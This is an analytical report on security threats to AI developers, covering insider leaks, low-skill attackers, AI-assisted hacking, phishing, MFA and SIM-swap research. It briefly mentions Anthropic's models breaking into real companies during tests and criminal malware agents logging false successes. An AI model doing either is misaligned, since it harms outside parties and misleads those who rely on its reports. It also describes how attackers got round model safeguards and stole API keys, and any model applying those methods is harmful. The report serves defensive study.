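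A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. Economic espionage requires that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government, but not that the government asked for it. Ding was an engineer who took files for a business and hoped for official support in China, so neither "state attack" nor "ordinary employee theft" describes the case well. Any office worker could have copied the files the way he did.

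xAI sued a former engineer in August 2025, alleging that he had copied confidential material about its Grok models before leaving for a job at OpenAI, and that he had tried to hide it by renaming files and deleting records. These are one side's claims in a civil case. If they are true, the engineer needed no more skill than Ding, and the buyer that the company feared was a rival down the road, not a foreign government.

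A third case, at OpenAI, involved a recording device rather than a computer break-in. In late September 2026, staff found the device plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. Someone had wrapped it in toilet paper to hide it, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). The FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer since July 2025, and prosecutors charged him with intercepting private conversations. He had no authority to attend meetings in the room. OpenAI said it had no sign that he had improperly obtained weights, source code or customer data.

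State involvement is disputed. Prosecutors allege that Alfozan was in frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family who wanted him to join an AI project in Saudi Arabia, and that he had booked a one-way flight there (ABC News, *OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say*, 2026). But his lawyer's bail request quoted prosecutors as admitting that they had found no new evidence that he stole trade secrets or worked as a Saudi agent. The judge granted bail in November partly because the evidence of spying for the Saudi government was too thin, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. Prosecutors replied that they were still investigating and asked the court to return him to custody, with a hearing due on 3 December (KQED, *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI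 Spy*, 2026). Alfozan has pleaded not guilty, and his trial is due to start in January 2027, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI窃听案嫌犯获准100万美元保释，将戴电子脚镣居家候审* (2026).

Hardware keys and compartments do not protect what executives say aloud in a room that other employees can enter. OpenAI's staff did find the device about two days after someone installed it, while Google took much longer to find Ding's uploads.

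### The twelve cases compared

The table lists the cases by year. "Low" skill means that the attacker needed no exploits and no unusual technical knowledge.

| Case | Attacker | Skill needed | Route | Asset reached | Control that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NovelAI, 2022 | Unidentified | Unknown | Break-in to code repositories, method not public | Weights, source code | Unknown |
| Google, 2022–23 | Engineer (convicted) | Low | Copying files to a personal account | Chip and data-centre secrets | Monitoring of copying by staff |
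| OpenAI forum, 2023 | Private individual, in OpenAI's view | Unknown | Not public | Staff discussions | Unknown |
| Llama, 2023 | Probably an approved researcher | Low | Passing on a permitted download | Weights | Reliance on licence terms |
| Mistral, 2024 | Customer's employee | Low | Posting the customer's copy online | Weights of an old model | Reliance on the customer |
| xAI, 2025 | Engineer (alleged) | Low | Copying files before leaving | Secrets about Grok | Checks on leavers |
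| Mixpanel, 2025 | Unidentified | Probably low | Text-message phishing, apparently | OpenAI customers' contact details | Supplier's staff logins |
| Mercor, 2026 | Two criminal groups, reportedly | High for the first step | Tampered open-source tool | Contractors' records, internal messages | Checks on outside software |
| Mythos Preview, 2026 | Chat group with a contractor in it | Low | Contractor's credentials and a guessed address | Use of a restricted model | Limits on the contractor's account |
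| Hacktron, 2026 | Security researchers | High | Two software flaws | Staff accounts, code repository | Forum software, single sign-on |
| OpenAI recorder, 2026 | Engineer (alleged) | Low | Hidden device | Executives' conversations | Access to the room |
| Cathedral, 2026 | Security company | High | Flaws in outside business software | Internal messages, salaries | Control of outside software |

Six of the twelve cases involved an insider, defined broadly as anyone who misuses access that the developer or its supplier gave them. Three relied on flawed or tampered software, and one, the Mixpanel case, relied on deceiving a person. The route in the other two is unknown. No state has been shown to have carried out any of the twelve, although Ding's conviction involves an intended benefit to a state, and prosecutors suspect a link to a state in the recorder case.

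Hacktron and Cathedral were looking for flaws to report, so their findings are some evidence about the defences but not about how often criminals attack. They also deceived nobody, so the small size of their teams doesn't make them evidence for social engineering. Of the ten remaining cases, six involved insiders, one involved a deceived person, one was a technical attack and two are unknown.

Seven of these ten cases apparently needed little skill, which supports the view that developers should worry about low-skill attacks. But the typical attacker was an engineer, a customer's employee or a contractor who already had access, rather than a stranger with a convincing story on the phone. The cases therefore support limiting what each account can reach and watching for unusual copying more directly than they support stricter rules for resetting passwords.

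In five of the ten cases, the weak point was outside the developer: the researchers who had Llama, Mistral's customer, Mixpanel, Mercor and the firm that evaluated Anthropic's models. Two of these cases are not independent, because the Discord group used what came out of Mercor.

### How much a dozen cases can show

The attackers' route in is known for eight of the ten cases, and one of those eight began with deception. Even if the eight were a random sample of all break-ins at AI companies, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the share that began with deception would run from under 1 per cent to about 53 per cent. Deception could therefore be rare or the most common way in.

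These incidents are also far from a random sample. Insider cases become public because employers sue and prosecutors file charges, and leaks of model weights become public because anyone can download them. Suppliers often have to notify people whose personal data is stolen. If an employee gave a caller a login code and the caller used it to read a few research documents, the incident would probably not become public in any of these ways. California's law would not require a report either, unless someone died or was hurt. Deception may therefore be underrepresented in the table, though good defences, such as the hardware keys that Anthropic's staff use, could also explain its absence.

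Sorting the cases involves judgement. Llama counts as an insider case on the assumption that an approved researcher leaked it, and two of the other insider cases are still allegations. Without those three, insiders account for three of the remaining five cases with a known route. They would still be the largest group, but a couple of new cases could change that.

None of the twelve is a theft of weights by a state. How strongly this suggests that states have failed or haven't tried depends on the chance that such a theft would have become public. If q is the probability, before looking at the public record, that a state has stolen a frontier model's weights, and r is the chance that such a theft would be publicly known by now, then the probability after finding no public case is q(1 − r) / (1 − qr). For state attacks r is probably low, because the experts whom RAND interviewed knew of many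 that never became public. With q at 0.5 and r at 0.1, the probability falls only from 50 per cent to 47.

The same formula gives a much lower probability of theft by attackers who want attention. A group like Lapsus$ that had copied a famous model would quite likely have boasted about it or put it online. If r is 0.9, a starting probability of 50 per cent falls to about 9 per cent. None of the known leaks involves a flagship model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so there is fairly good reason to think that no publicity-seeking group has stolen one. There is much less reason to think that no state has, which supports putting states first. This argument applies only to weights, because unpublished methods and customers' conversations are easier to copy and attackers would be less keen to announce that they had them.

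Developers also miss intrusions that leave records in their own systems. In July 2026, Anthropic discovered by searching its records that its models had broken into three real companies during tests, which neither it nor the companies had noticed (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Unlike those models, a state that wanted a model's weights would try to hide its intrusion from later investigation.

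States may also have had less need to steal weights than the debate assumes. Chinese firms get some of the abilities of American models by training on their answers, without entering anyone's network. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) calls this practice an attack on the model. If it works well enough, some of the thefts we would expect may not have happened. That would be a poor reason for confidence in the labs' defences, because the incentive to steal would return as soon as developers blocked the copying of answers. US intelligence already warns that China is using both hacking and social engineering, in the form of "honey traps", or feigned romance, to get AI technology, according to The Korea Daily's *China AI Espionage* (2026).

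## What research on offenders shows about skill, recruitment and AI help

How many low-skill attackers would try to get into an AI lab, and how hard they would try, depends on who they are, what they want and what deters them. We can't work out either from a list of past incidents, but police files, court cases and criminals' own forums give some idea. Most of this evidence covers people who the police caught or who post openly, and little of it was collected with AI companies in mind.

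### How young offenders start

The National Crime Agency's *Pathways Into Cyber Crime* (2017), a British police study, draws on academic research and interviews with a few offenders. For its later study, *Youth Pathways into Cyber Crime in the UK* (2022), the agency also analysed the records of 188 people whom schools, local police and its own investigators had reported between 2017 and 2020. Suspects in the agency's 2015 cyber cases had an average age of 17, compared with 37 in its drugs cases, according to Professional Security. Teenagers may be easier to catch, so these ages don't show that most hackers are teenagers.

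The usual route starts with online games. A player pays a cheap service to flood an opponent's internet connection with traffic, which knocks the opponent out of the game. The opponent looks into how it happened, finds the same service and takes revenge. In other cases, a teenager has a social media account taken over, often by someone they know, and learns to do the same. Beginners often learn from online videos before they talk to anyone on a hacking forum. Some then break into their school's network to get round its restrictions or to test themselves.

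The agency was not very sure of the details. It called it a "realistic possibility" that most young offenders start between 13 and 17, and it uses that phrase for a chance of only 40 to 50 per cent. It also contradicted itself on whether users of these flooding services know they are breaking the law, writing in one place that most don't and in another that a minority don't.

Few of these teenagers become dangerous to a well-defended company. Of 67 young people involved in flooding attacks, eight (12 per cent) went on to more serious computer crime, although with so few cases the true share could be from about 6 to 22 per cent. Even a small share matters if many teenagers start, because the groups that attack companies need only a few recruits.

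### How groups recruit and divide the work

Lapsus$, Scattered Spider and ShinyHunters all grew out of a loose network called the Com, short for the Community, according to Infosecurity Magazine (2026). In a public warning, the FBI (2025) estimates, without explaining how, that the Com has thousands of current or recent members, typically aged 11 to 25 and mostly English-speaking. Members find recruits on gaming sites and social media. Some deliberately recruit minors, wrongly believing that the US justice system can't pursue people that young. Members form a team for a particular job, bring in someone with a skill they lack, and later split up.

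Court records describe one partnership in detail. In August 2024 Thalha Jubair, then 18, and Owen Flowers, then 17, broke into the computers of Transport for London (TfL), the city's public transport operator. US prosecutors accuse Jubair of taking part in about 120 of Scattered Spider's break-ins. The pair got incomplete login details for TfL staff from criminal marketplaces, then asked for a reset of the second login proof, which they got after several attempts. The National Crime Agency reported that, once inside, they worked together through a shared online workspace and messaged each other on Telegram, while Flowers recorded videos of Jubair moving around TfL's systems. They also streamed some of the attack to a live audience.

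Flowers and Jubair were not beginners. In *R v Flowers and Jubair* (Judiciary of England and Wales, 2026), Mr Justice Turner called the intrusion "sophisticated" and treated their expertise as a reason for a heavier sentence, since it meant they probably understood the damage they could do. The FBI likewise describes the hackers in the Com as technically sophisticated. Police and prosecutors have some reason to stress the skill of people they have caught, but the pair's methods after the reset seem to have required more than sounding convincing on the phone.

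Others learn on the job. Noah Urban, a young Florida man, was the first member of Scattered Spider to be sentenced. His lawyer told the court that older co-conspirators had taught him (Claims Journal's *Scattered Spider Member Sentenced to 10 Years in String of Hacks* (2025)). A defence lawyer would probably say this regardless, but it fits the British finding that offenders learn from their social circle.

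Offenders can also buy the skills they lack. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) describes how computer crime has become a service industry in which some groups sell access to companies they have broken into and others rent out networks of infected machines. Most of the technical work relies on tools that somebody else made, so running the business often matters more than hacking ability. The caller who tricks a lab's help desk may therefore be the least skilled person involved, and the caller's mistakes are a poor guide to what the group could do with the stolen account.

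The Com also puts employees at risk of violence. The FBI reports that feuds among SIM swappers grew into a trade in violence for hire, with price lists for shootings, kidnappings and assaults. Hackers in the network also make false emergency calls that send armed police to someone's home, sometimes to distract a company while they are inside its systems. Most of this violence arises from quarrels between members, but a researcher with access to valuable models would be an obvious target for threats. Lab staff need a contact they can reach at any hour to report threats at home, without fear of losing their jobs.

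### Money, status and curiosity

Findings about motive differ depending on who is studied. The young people in the National Crime Agency's 2017 interviews talked mostly about completing a challenge and proving themselves to other hackers. An 18-year-old arrested for getting into a US government website said, "I did it to impress the people in the hacking community" (Infosecurity Magazine). The FBI, looking at people further into crime, considers cryptocurrency theft the main motive for many in the Com.

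The court cases fit the FBI's view better. The US Department of Justice announced that Tyler Buchanan, a British member of the same group as Urban, had admitted to a scheme that stole at least $8 million in virtual currency from individuals. A judge ordered Urban to repay $13 million to more than 30 victims, according to The Record. But prosecutors probably find it easier to build a case around missing money than around a break-in done for fun, so court cases may overrepresent offenders motivated by money.

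Money and status are hard to separate for these hackers. Members of the Com's hacking groups gain standing through their skills and the size of their cryptocurrency balances, which they show off by sharing their screens. Mr Justice Turner found that "selfish bravado" was part of the motive for the TfL attack. A famous AI company might well appeal to such hackers as a target.

Such attackers are a small minority. The National Crime Agency told Infosecurity Magazine that a few attacks in Britain came from residents who partly wanted notoriety, while criminals abroad carried out the vast majority for money. A lab that planned only for bored teenagers would be preparing for a minority even of its criminal attackers.

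### Whether an AI lab would attract them

Judging by the record of Buchanan and Urban, an AI lab would be a fairly poor target. It has no cryptocurrency wallets to empty, and a thief can't quickly turn a training recipe into cash. Customers' details might help a criminal find richer victims, but plenty of other companies hold such details too.

That may be changing, because access to AI models has become something to steal. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers misuse that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. One case involves a Russian-speaking attacker who used to break into hotel-booking and financial platforms for money. The attacker tricked an AI supplier's automated testing system into revealing its keys to several developers' models, then went after about thirty AI companies in four days with similar methods. The attacker tried more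 than a dozen ways to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. Anthropic says all of them failed.

This is the best evidence that an ordinary criminal may target the AI industry deliberately rather than by chance. But it is only one case, and the attacker relied more on technical tricks than on talking to people. People can also target the industry out of curiosity, as the Discord group that used Mythos Preview to build simple websites apparently did.

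According to Anthropic, criminals can sell stolen AI keys, use them to run attacks at the owner's expense, or make attacks look like the owner's activity. Hughes and colleagues found an active trade in chatbot accounts on criminal forums, where many users kept hitting usage limits and wanted cheap premium access. *AI Security 2026* (2026), a report by the security company Sophos, also documents sales of keys for Claude, ChatGPT and Grok.

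This trade weakens the economic argument that few criminals would find a lab worth attacking. But someone who just wants cheap access to Claude can find much easier victims than Anthropic, and in the cases Anthropic describes, the stolen keys came from its customers. Someone who wants an unreleased model has to target the developer or one of the few outsiders with early access. Criminals serving this demand therefore have the most reason to target restricted models and the partners who can use them, and less reason to look for research notes.

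### What makes them stop

Early warnings seem to work on beginners. British police visit or write to young people they think are drifting into computer crime and offer workshops on the law and on legal careers in security. Of the 188 people in the National Crime Agency's sample, the police knew of only nine who had offended again, just under 5 per cent. The figure excludes undetected offences, and the agency did not compare the sample with similar people it left alone. Many in the sample might have stopped anyway, because most young offenders at this level give up after contact with the police or when they leave the gaming circles that encouraged them.

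Warnings did not stop the two who attacked TfL. West Midlands Police ordered Flowers to stop in October 2023 and offered him training, which he declined. When police arrested him on 6 September 2024, days after the TfL break-in, he was attacking two American healthcare companies. He then broke his bail conditions twice. Jubair started offending at 14 and had 22 previous convictions. He was one of the teenagers behind the earlier Lapsus$ break-ins, and in 2023 a court gave him a youth rehabilitation order for crimes connected with the group.

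Arrests did more than warnings, mainly by taking people away from their computers. The National Crime Agency says its action against the two men effectively halted Scattered Spider, and Microsoft agreed that the arrests had seriously reduced the group's capabilities. The judge sentenced each man to five and a half years in July 2026. But stopping one group did not stop others from using the same method. By January 2026, four months after police arrested both men, callers using the ShinyHunters name were tricking employees again.

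Long sentences deter only people who expect to get caught. Young offenders told the agency's researchers they believed that the police had little interest in minor hacking and that the internet hid them. Urban received ten years, two more than prosecutors had asked for, but that may not deter a 15-year-old who thinks he is anonymous. It is also unclear how many young offenders stop offending as they get older. The agency had at most about five years to see whether the people in its 188 cases offended again, which is too short to tell.

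A lab can't do much about any of this except report break-ins quickly. The agency said it probably would not have won the TfL convictions if the company had not gone to the police early. But a lab can control how much effort an attack takes, and the TfL case suggests that refusing a caller once is not enough. If a help desk turns a caller away without recording the call, the caller can try another member of staff. Flagging the account after the first refusal would give staff a reason to be more suspicious of later attempts.

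### What Anthropic learned from 832 banned accounts

Until recently, an attacker who got past the help desk still needed someone with technical knowledge to make much use of the account. An AI model might now fill that role. The largest public study of this is *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, by three Anthropic employees (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026). It covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026, and matches each user's requests to Claude with a standard catalogue of attack techniques. The table shows the share of accounts that used Claude for some of the main purposes.

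| Use of the model | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Writing malware | 67% |
| Disguising files or code | 65% |
| Collecting data from a compromised computer | 56% |
| Disabling or weakening security tools | 55% |
| Moving from one computer to others in a network | 6.5% |

Most of these people used AI to prepare tools. Only 54 accounts used it to move through a network after a break-in, which is when someone who had tricked an employee would most need help.

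Guru and colleagues gave every account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the threat the user posed, how much the model contributed and the actual or possible harm. They then removed skill from the score and checked whether technically skilled users scored higher. The correlation was only 0.28, so differences in skill accounted for about 8 per cent of the variation in risk. The number of techniques a person used predicted risk just as weakly. The 54 accounts that moved through networks averaged 56 points, compared with 47 for the whole group, but part of that gap arises because the scoring gives extra weight to this sort of activity.

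The way accounts were selected may also partly explain the weak link between skill and risk. The study included only accounts that Anthropic had noticed, banned and recorded in detail. If either great skill or serious harm could bring a user to the company's attention, the sample would contain few people with neither, which would make skill and harm look less closely related than they are.

Guru and colleagues think that orchestration, rather than skill, now separates the most dangerous attackers from the rest. They mean the software an attacker builds around a model so that the model can carry out successive stages of an attack without instructions. Their main example is a suspected Chinese state campaign from 2025, which scored 100 even though it used about as many techniques as dozens of medium-risk accounts. But the catalogue has no entry for orchestration, so they could not measure it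 across all 832 accounts. Their figures support the claim that skill predicts risk poorly, but the evidence that orchestration predicts it well comes largely from one operation, which was probably not the work of amateurs.

The share of accounts at medium risk or higher rose from 33 per cent in the first half of the year to 56 per cent in the second. Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may explain some of the increase. They also saw more people with low or moderate skill using the model during live attacks, which would be the more worrying explanation for a lab.

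### What individual attackers did with AI

Anthropic's September 2026 threat report goes further than the study of banned accounts and concludes that an attacker no longer has to be sophisticated to carry out a sophisticated attack. Its strongest case is a lone French-speaking activist who attacked European political parties, media and think tanks in spring 2026. The activist broke into at least 14 of 42 targets and paid nothing for the AI, because the whole campaign ran on stolen keys. With Claude's help, the activist developed a working attack on a previously unknown flaw in WordPress, the website software, and used it on at least four sites.

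The same report describes people whom Anthropic suspects of working with ShinyHunters. One of them downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and used software to search them for passwords and keys that developers had left inside. This person carelessly revealed the address of a server used in the attacks, yet used what the search found in most of the break-ins that Anthropic linked to them. In another of the group's attacks, the intruder went from one stolen developer key to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. At that speed, an employee who gives a caller a login code in the morning and reports it after lunch may be too late to stop the attack.

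These cases are limited as evidence because Anthropic chose them for being unusual and cannot show what the same people could have done without AI. Some of these people clearly knew a good deal. The activist designed a custom scanning tool and tested the WordPress attack in a practice environment before using it. A separate spying operation, which found unknown flaws in security products, had two undergraduates among its operators, but they were studying computing and one had been an intern at a security company.

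Anthropic wrote that the attacks were "familiar" and that what had changed was their cost. People still chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to make money. None of the hacking cases involved Fable or Mythos, Anthropic's most capable models, so the cases don't show what an attacker could do with those models.

### The case that AI has changed little

Hughes and colleagues studied the same question from the criminals' side and reached a much less alarming conclusion. They collected 97,895 AI-related discussions from between November 2022 and December 2025 in the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre's archive of underground forums. Software sorted the discussions by topic, and two researchers read about 3,200 of them closely. One of the researchers also read more than 20,000 others.

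The researchers found a lot of excitement about AI but little successful use of it for hacking. Beginners got little from it because ready-made tools were easier to use and they couldn't tell when the model's code was wrong. Experienced programmers saved some time, mostly on ordinary work not specific to crime. The researchers saw no credible account of anyone using a chatbot to find a new software flaw. Safety measures on the main models also hindered users, who by late 2024 complained that workarounds lasted a week or less.

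Part of their explanation is that newcomers want friends and a reputation in the group as much as knowledge, and a chatbot can't give them the first two. This fits what young offenders told the National Crime Agency about wanting to belong. If the Com attracts teenagers for similar reasons, even a model that could teach them everything would not replace it.

AI has improved quickly since most of those discussions, so Hughes and colleagues read 575 more threads from a sample running to 10 July 2026. Forum users had started adopting Claude for programming in large numbers from January, much as ordinary companies had. Newcomers still complained that they couldn't get anything useful out of it, and people mostly used AI agents for routine chores. The researchers advised industry and police not to panic.

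This evidence comes from open forums, which are a poor place to look for people who organise on Telegram and Discord, as the TfL attackers and many others in the Com do. Anyone with a working method also has good reason to keep quiet about it. Hughes and colleagues reply that a real breakthrough would have produced a visible trade in new tools. Sophos has since seen a little of that, including advertisements for AI voice bots and a criminal recruiter seeking someone skilled at writing prompts, but its researchers also found many sceptics.

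Sophos concludes that AI speeds up attacks but rarely invents new ones. In May 2026 it found a criminal running about a dozen AI agents that wrote malware and tested it against security products, including Sophos's. The agents had cut weeks of work to days. They recorded success in their notes almost every time, which the evidence did not fully support, but the criminal still stole data and deployed ransomware.

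The optimistic and pessimistic accounts can both be right, because they describe different people. Hughes and colleagues studied ordinary forum users, while Anthropic picked out the most striking cases on its platform. To use invented numbers, suppose the Com has 5,000 members and AI enables one in 500 to run a serious intrusion alone. The typical member would be no more dangerous than before, and a survey of forum posts would probably find nothing, but there would be ten new capable attackers. A lab has to worry about the few who succeed, so evidence that most beginners fail with AI is only mildly reassuring.

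### AI-written messages and AI phone calls

In 2024, Fred Heiding and colleagues directly tested whether AI can carry out social engineering by sending phishing emails to 101 volunteers. An AI system that researched its targets and wrote to them without human help got 54 per cent to click on a link, the same as human experts, while generic phishing emails got 12 per cent. With only about 25 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of 20 percentage points between the AI and the experts, but the gap between personalised and generic emails is too large to put down to chance.

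An attacker who gets someone to click a link also still has much to do before breaking in, especially at a company that uses hardware keys. The result matters more for the effort phishing takes. A criminal who once had to choose between quality and volume can now use AI to send a thousand good emails.

Phone calls are closer to the attacks that worked on large companies. João Figueiredo and colleagues, also in 2024, built an AI system that phoned people and tried to get sensitive information out of them. It succeeded with many of their 240 participants, including some whom the researchers had warned about such calls. The participants knew they were in an experiment and had nothing to lose, so a help-desk worker whose job depends on the answer might be harder to fool. On the other hand, the system used models that are now more than two years old.

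There is less evidence of criminals doing this to companies. Sophos found favourable reviews of the voice bots on sale, but sellers can write their own reviews. In the forums Hughes and colleagues read, users who discussed fake voices in corporate fraud were mostly speculating about news stories. One user who sold sexual content under a false identity did claim to answer customers in a cloned voice and, occasionally, with a fake face on live video.

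AI may help some social engineers much more than others. Scattered Spider's callers were mostly young English speakers who already sounded like the American and British employees they pretended to be, so a voice bot would mainly save them time. It would do more for criminals who know how to use a stolen account but can't pass for a colleague on the phone. Since most criminals who attack British companies work from abroad, voice bots could add a lot of callers. They would also weaken any check that relies on a voice or an accent, but not the practice of calling the employee back at a number on file.

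### Whether "low-skill" still describes them

The French-speaking activist shows why "low-skill" is a difficult term to apply. The activist had an attack on an unknown flaw, so was not a low-skill attacker, but was still one person with little sign of money or backing. In 2024, RAND's experts gave lone attackers low scores for using such flaws. This one case makes those scores look dated, but it doesn't overturn them, because ordinary websites are much easier to break into than a frontier lab.

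AI help also makes headcount a worse measure of an attacker. RAND classifies attackers on the assumption that a bigger operation needs more people and time, but AI agents can now remove some of the need for both. A lab that sees thirty attempts in four days, or a search running through its systems all night, can no longer take that as a sign of a large organisation. The "low-skill" label is still useful for methods such as a phone call to the help desk, but applying it to people could lead a lab to assume that a teenager who got in would not know what to do next.

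## Tests of login and account-recovery controls

Researchers at Google, Microsoft and Princeton have measured how often several common login controls fail, and others have tested whether training makes employees harder to deceive.

### Why attackers can relay a code but not a key

Suppose an employee follows a link to a copy of her company's login page and types in her password. The attacker's software immediately enters it on the real page, which texts her a code. She thinks she is logging in, so the code doesn't surprise her. She types it into the fake page, and the software passes it on. The attacker can then log in without having her phone, because the code shows only that whoever entered it could get it from her.

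Codes from an authenticator app can also be phished. The app calculates a new code every 30 to 60 seconds from the time and a secret it shares with the site. Nothing travels over the phone network, so a SIM swap doesn't help the attacker. But *Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover* (Doerfler, Marincenko and colleagues, 2019) points out that the app can't check which page the employee is looking at. Software can relay a code in a second or two, usually before it expires.

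If the login uses a phone prompt, the attacker does not have to relay anything. The attacker's attempt to log in to the real site triggers the prompt, and the employee approves it because she thinks it is for her own login.

Number matching requires the employee to type a number from the login screen into the prompt. It is a good defence against MFA fatigue because the number is on the attacker's screen, not the employee's. A guess at a two-digit number works about one time in a hundred. Number matching is much weaker against a fake login page, which can show the employee the number the genuine page gave the attacker. An attacker posing as the help desk can also tell the employee the number.

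A hardware security key removes the employee's judgement from this step. When she registers the key with a site, it creates a pair of linked numbers for that site's web address. The private number never leaves the key, and the site stores the public one. A login then goes as follows:

1. The site sends a new random number, called a challenge.
2. The browser passes the challenge to the key, along with the address of the page that is actually open.
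3. The key uses the private number for that address to sign the challenge, which means doing a calculation that nobody without the private number could do.
4. The site uses the public number to check the signature, and also checks that the signed address is its own.

The process fails at the third step on a fake page, because the key holds no private number for the fake address. A more convincing page or a faster attacker doesn't change this. The employee can't read the private number out over the phone either, because she never sees it. A passkey works the same way, but its private number can be stored on a phone or computer instead of on a separate key.

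### The attack on Twilio and Cloudflare

In the summer of 2022, employees at Twilio and Cloudflare gave away their passwords in what was very probably a single phishing campaign. Twilio sends texts and calls for other businesses, and Cloudflare provides network and security services.

Cloudflare (2022) reported that on 20 July at least 76 of its employees received texts in less than a minute, some on their personal phones. The texts linked to a copy of the company's login page, at an address the attackers had registered less than 40 minutes earlier. The page forwarded each password to the attackers through Telegram and then asked for a code from an authenticator app. Three employees entered their passwords, and the attackers tried them on the genuine page. They could not log in because Cloudflare didn't use app codes and instead required a hardware key, which it had given to every employee,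 for every internal application.

Twilio did much worse. According to Twilio's *Incident Report* (2022), the attackers sent hundreds of texts to current and former employees in mid-July, posing as the IT department and claiming that a password had expired or a schedule had changed. Some employees entered their credentials, which the attackers used to get into internal administrative tools. Twilio became aware of the intrusion on 4 August and last saw unauthorised activity on 9 August. The attackers accessed the data of 209 customers and added their own devices to 93 people's accounts on Authy, a Twilio app that generates login codes. The same attackers had probably also tricked a Twilio employee over the phone in June. Twilio later gave all its staff hardware keys.

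This is stronger evidence than most comparisons of two companies because Cloudflare could see where the attack failed. Its records contain login attempts that had a correct password but failed at the hardware key, so the keys, rather than luck or alert staff, prevented those three logins.

It is harder to say what hardware keys would have done for Twilio, because the companies also differed in how fast they reacted. Cloudflare's employees started reporting the texts almost at once, and within about two minutes the company had blocked the fake page on work devices. Twilio has not said what second login factor its employees used, so we can't tell from this case how much better keys are than app codes. If hardware keys had stopped the attackers at Twilio, they might also have gone back to phone calls, which had already worked for them in June.

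Cloudflare had other protection besides the keys. The fake page was also set up to download a program for controlling the victim's computer remotely. No employee got that far, and Cloudflare says its security software would have blocked the installation. The company sells some of the products it praises in its account of the attack, but the point about the keys doesn't depend on those products.

### How often each control fails

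The most useful figures by type of attacker come from the 2019 study by Doerfler and colleagues at Google and New York University. They examined attempts to hijack Google accounts between February and May 2018. Google had asked for extra proof of identity whenever a login looked suspicious, and the researchers counted how often the hijacker supplied it. Their data covered 300,000 attempts by automated bots, 50,867 challenges to phishers and 453 challenges to attackers who had targeted a specific person.

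| Extra proof | Bots stopped | Phishers stopped | Targeted attackers stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location of last login | 100% | 10% | |
| Phone number on file, with no code sent | 100% | 26% | 50% |
| Code sent to a backup email address | 100% | 92% | |
| App code | 100% | 94% | |
| Texted code | 100% | 96% | 76% |
| Phone prompt | 100% | 99% | 90% |
| Security key | 100% | 100% | |

The gaps are cases with too few attempts to give a percentage. Almost any control stops bots, so a company that judges its login controls by the number of attacks blocked will think they are all excellent. The last column is more relevant to an AI developer, and it shows that texted codes let through about one attempt in four. Prompts did better, and Doerfler and colleagues think this is partly because a prompt shows the device type and location of the person logging in, which gives the account's owner a chance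 to notice a stranger.

Targeted attacks can be cheap. *New research* (Thomas and Moscicki, 2019), a Google blog post about the study, describes hackers for hire who charged around $750 to break into one account and kept trying for a month or more. RAND's weakest class of attacker has a budget of up to $1,000, so someone in that class could pay for a targeted attack without being able to carry one out.

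The perfect score for security keys rests on very little data. The study gives a margin of error of 28 percentage points for keys against phishers, which implies about a dozen attempts. Just two targeted attacks involved keys, and both failed. Thomas and Moscicki add that no one who relied exclusively on keys fell for targeted phishing during the investigation, but they don't say how many such people there were. The better reason to trust keys is that we know why a fake page can't use them. The small samples and Cloudflare's experience are consistent with that.

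*How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?* (Meyer, Burt and colleagues, 2023) is a Microsoft study of business accounts, which are closer to a lab's. Specialists had reviewed accounts because of suspicious activity between April and September 2022 and confirmed 1,525 break-ins on those with MFA. From a random sample of all accounts, the researchers estimated that the reviews had caught about 2.6 per cent of such cases, which put the true total at around 59,000. They did the same for accounts without MFA. Attackers had got into an estimated 0.0079 per cent of accounts with MFA and 1.0071 per cent of those without, so the reduction in risk was 1 − 0.0079/1.0071, or 99.22 per cent.

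That figure probably overstates how well MFA protects accounts. Companies that turn it on are likely to take other precautions too, and most criminals who meet MFA on one account can move on to another that lacks it, which someone trying to get into one particular lab can't do.

The researchers' second measurement partly avoids this problem. It covered 7,861 accounts with MFA whose leaked passwords attackers had tried to use. MFA kept the attackers out of 98.6 per cent of them. It failed 1.66 per cent of the time with texted codes, 0.99 per cent with app codes and 0.97 per cent with app prompts. Even at the 0.97 per cent rate, attackers who had the passwords of 200 employees would have about an 86 per cent chance of breaking into at least one account, assuming each account's chance of failing was independent.

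Neither study separates prompts that use number matching from those that don't, so their results don't show how much number matching would help a lab. The Cyber Safety Review Board learned of companies that used number matching against Lapsus$, but the Board did not measure its effect.

Both datasets are also old, and the callers Mandiant described in January 2026 were still collecting codes through fake pages. The failure rates for codes and prompts may therefore be higher today, at least for companies that attackers target deliberately. The keys' protection should have weakened less, because it never depended on relaying being difficult.

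### How phone companies check callers

A login code sent by text is only as secure as the phone number that receives it. Lee, Kaiser and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study of Wireless Carrier Authentication for SIM Swaps*, tested how five US phone companies protected their customers' numbers. The Princeton researchers opened ten prepaid accounts with each company and used them for at least a week. Research assistants then phoned customer service, said their SIM card was faulty and asked to move the number to a new one. They played an attacker who knew only the customer's name and phone number, and they followed a script instead of trying to charm or pressure anyone.

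"An Empirical Study of Wireless Carrier Authentication for SIM Swaps" tested whether callers posing as a customer could get five US prepaid carriers to move the customer's phone number to a new SIM card. The callers tried each carrier ten times and succeeded in 39 of 50 calls. AT&T, T-Mobile and Verizon moved the number all ten times, Tracfone six times and US Mobile three times.

At the three largest companies, the rules themselves were insecure. Staff accepted callers who could name recently dialled numbers or give details of the last payment, and an attacker can create both. He can leave a message that gets the customer to call a number he knows, or he can add credit to the customer's account with a refill card and then quote that payment. Callers who failed several harder questions could still get through by passing one of these checks.

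At the two smaller companies, the simulated attacker couldn't answer any of the questions. In nine calls, staff went ahead without a successful check. Some employees also gave hints. One at AT&T told the caller whether his guesses at a date were getting closer.

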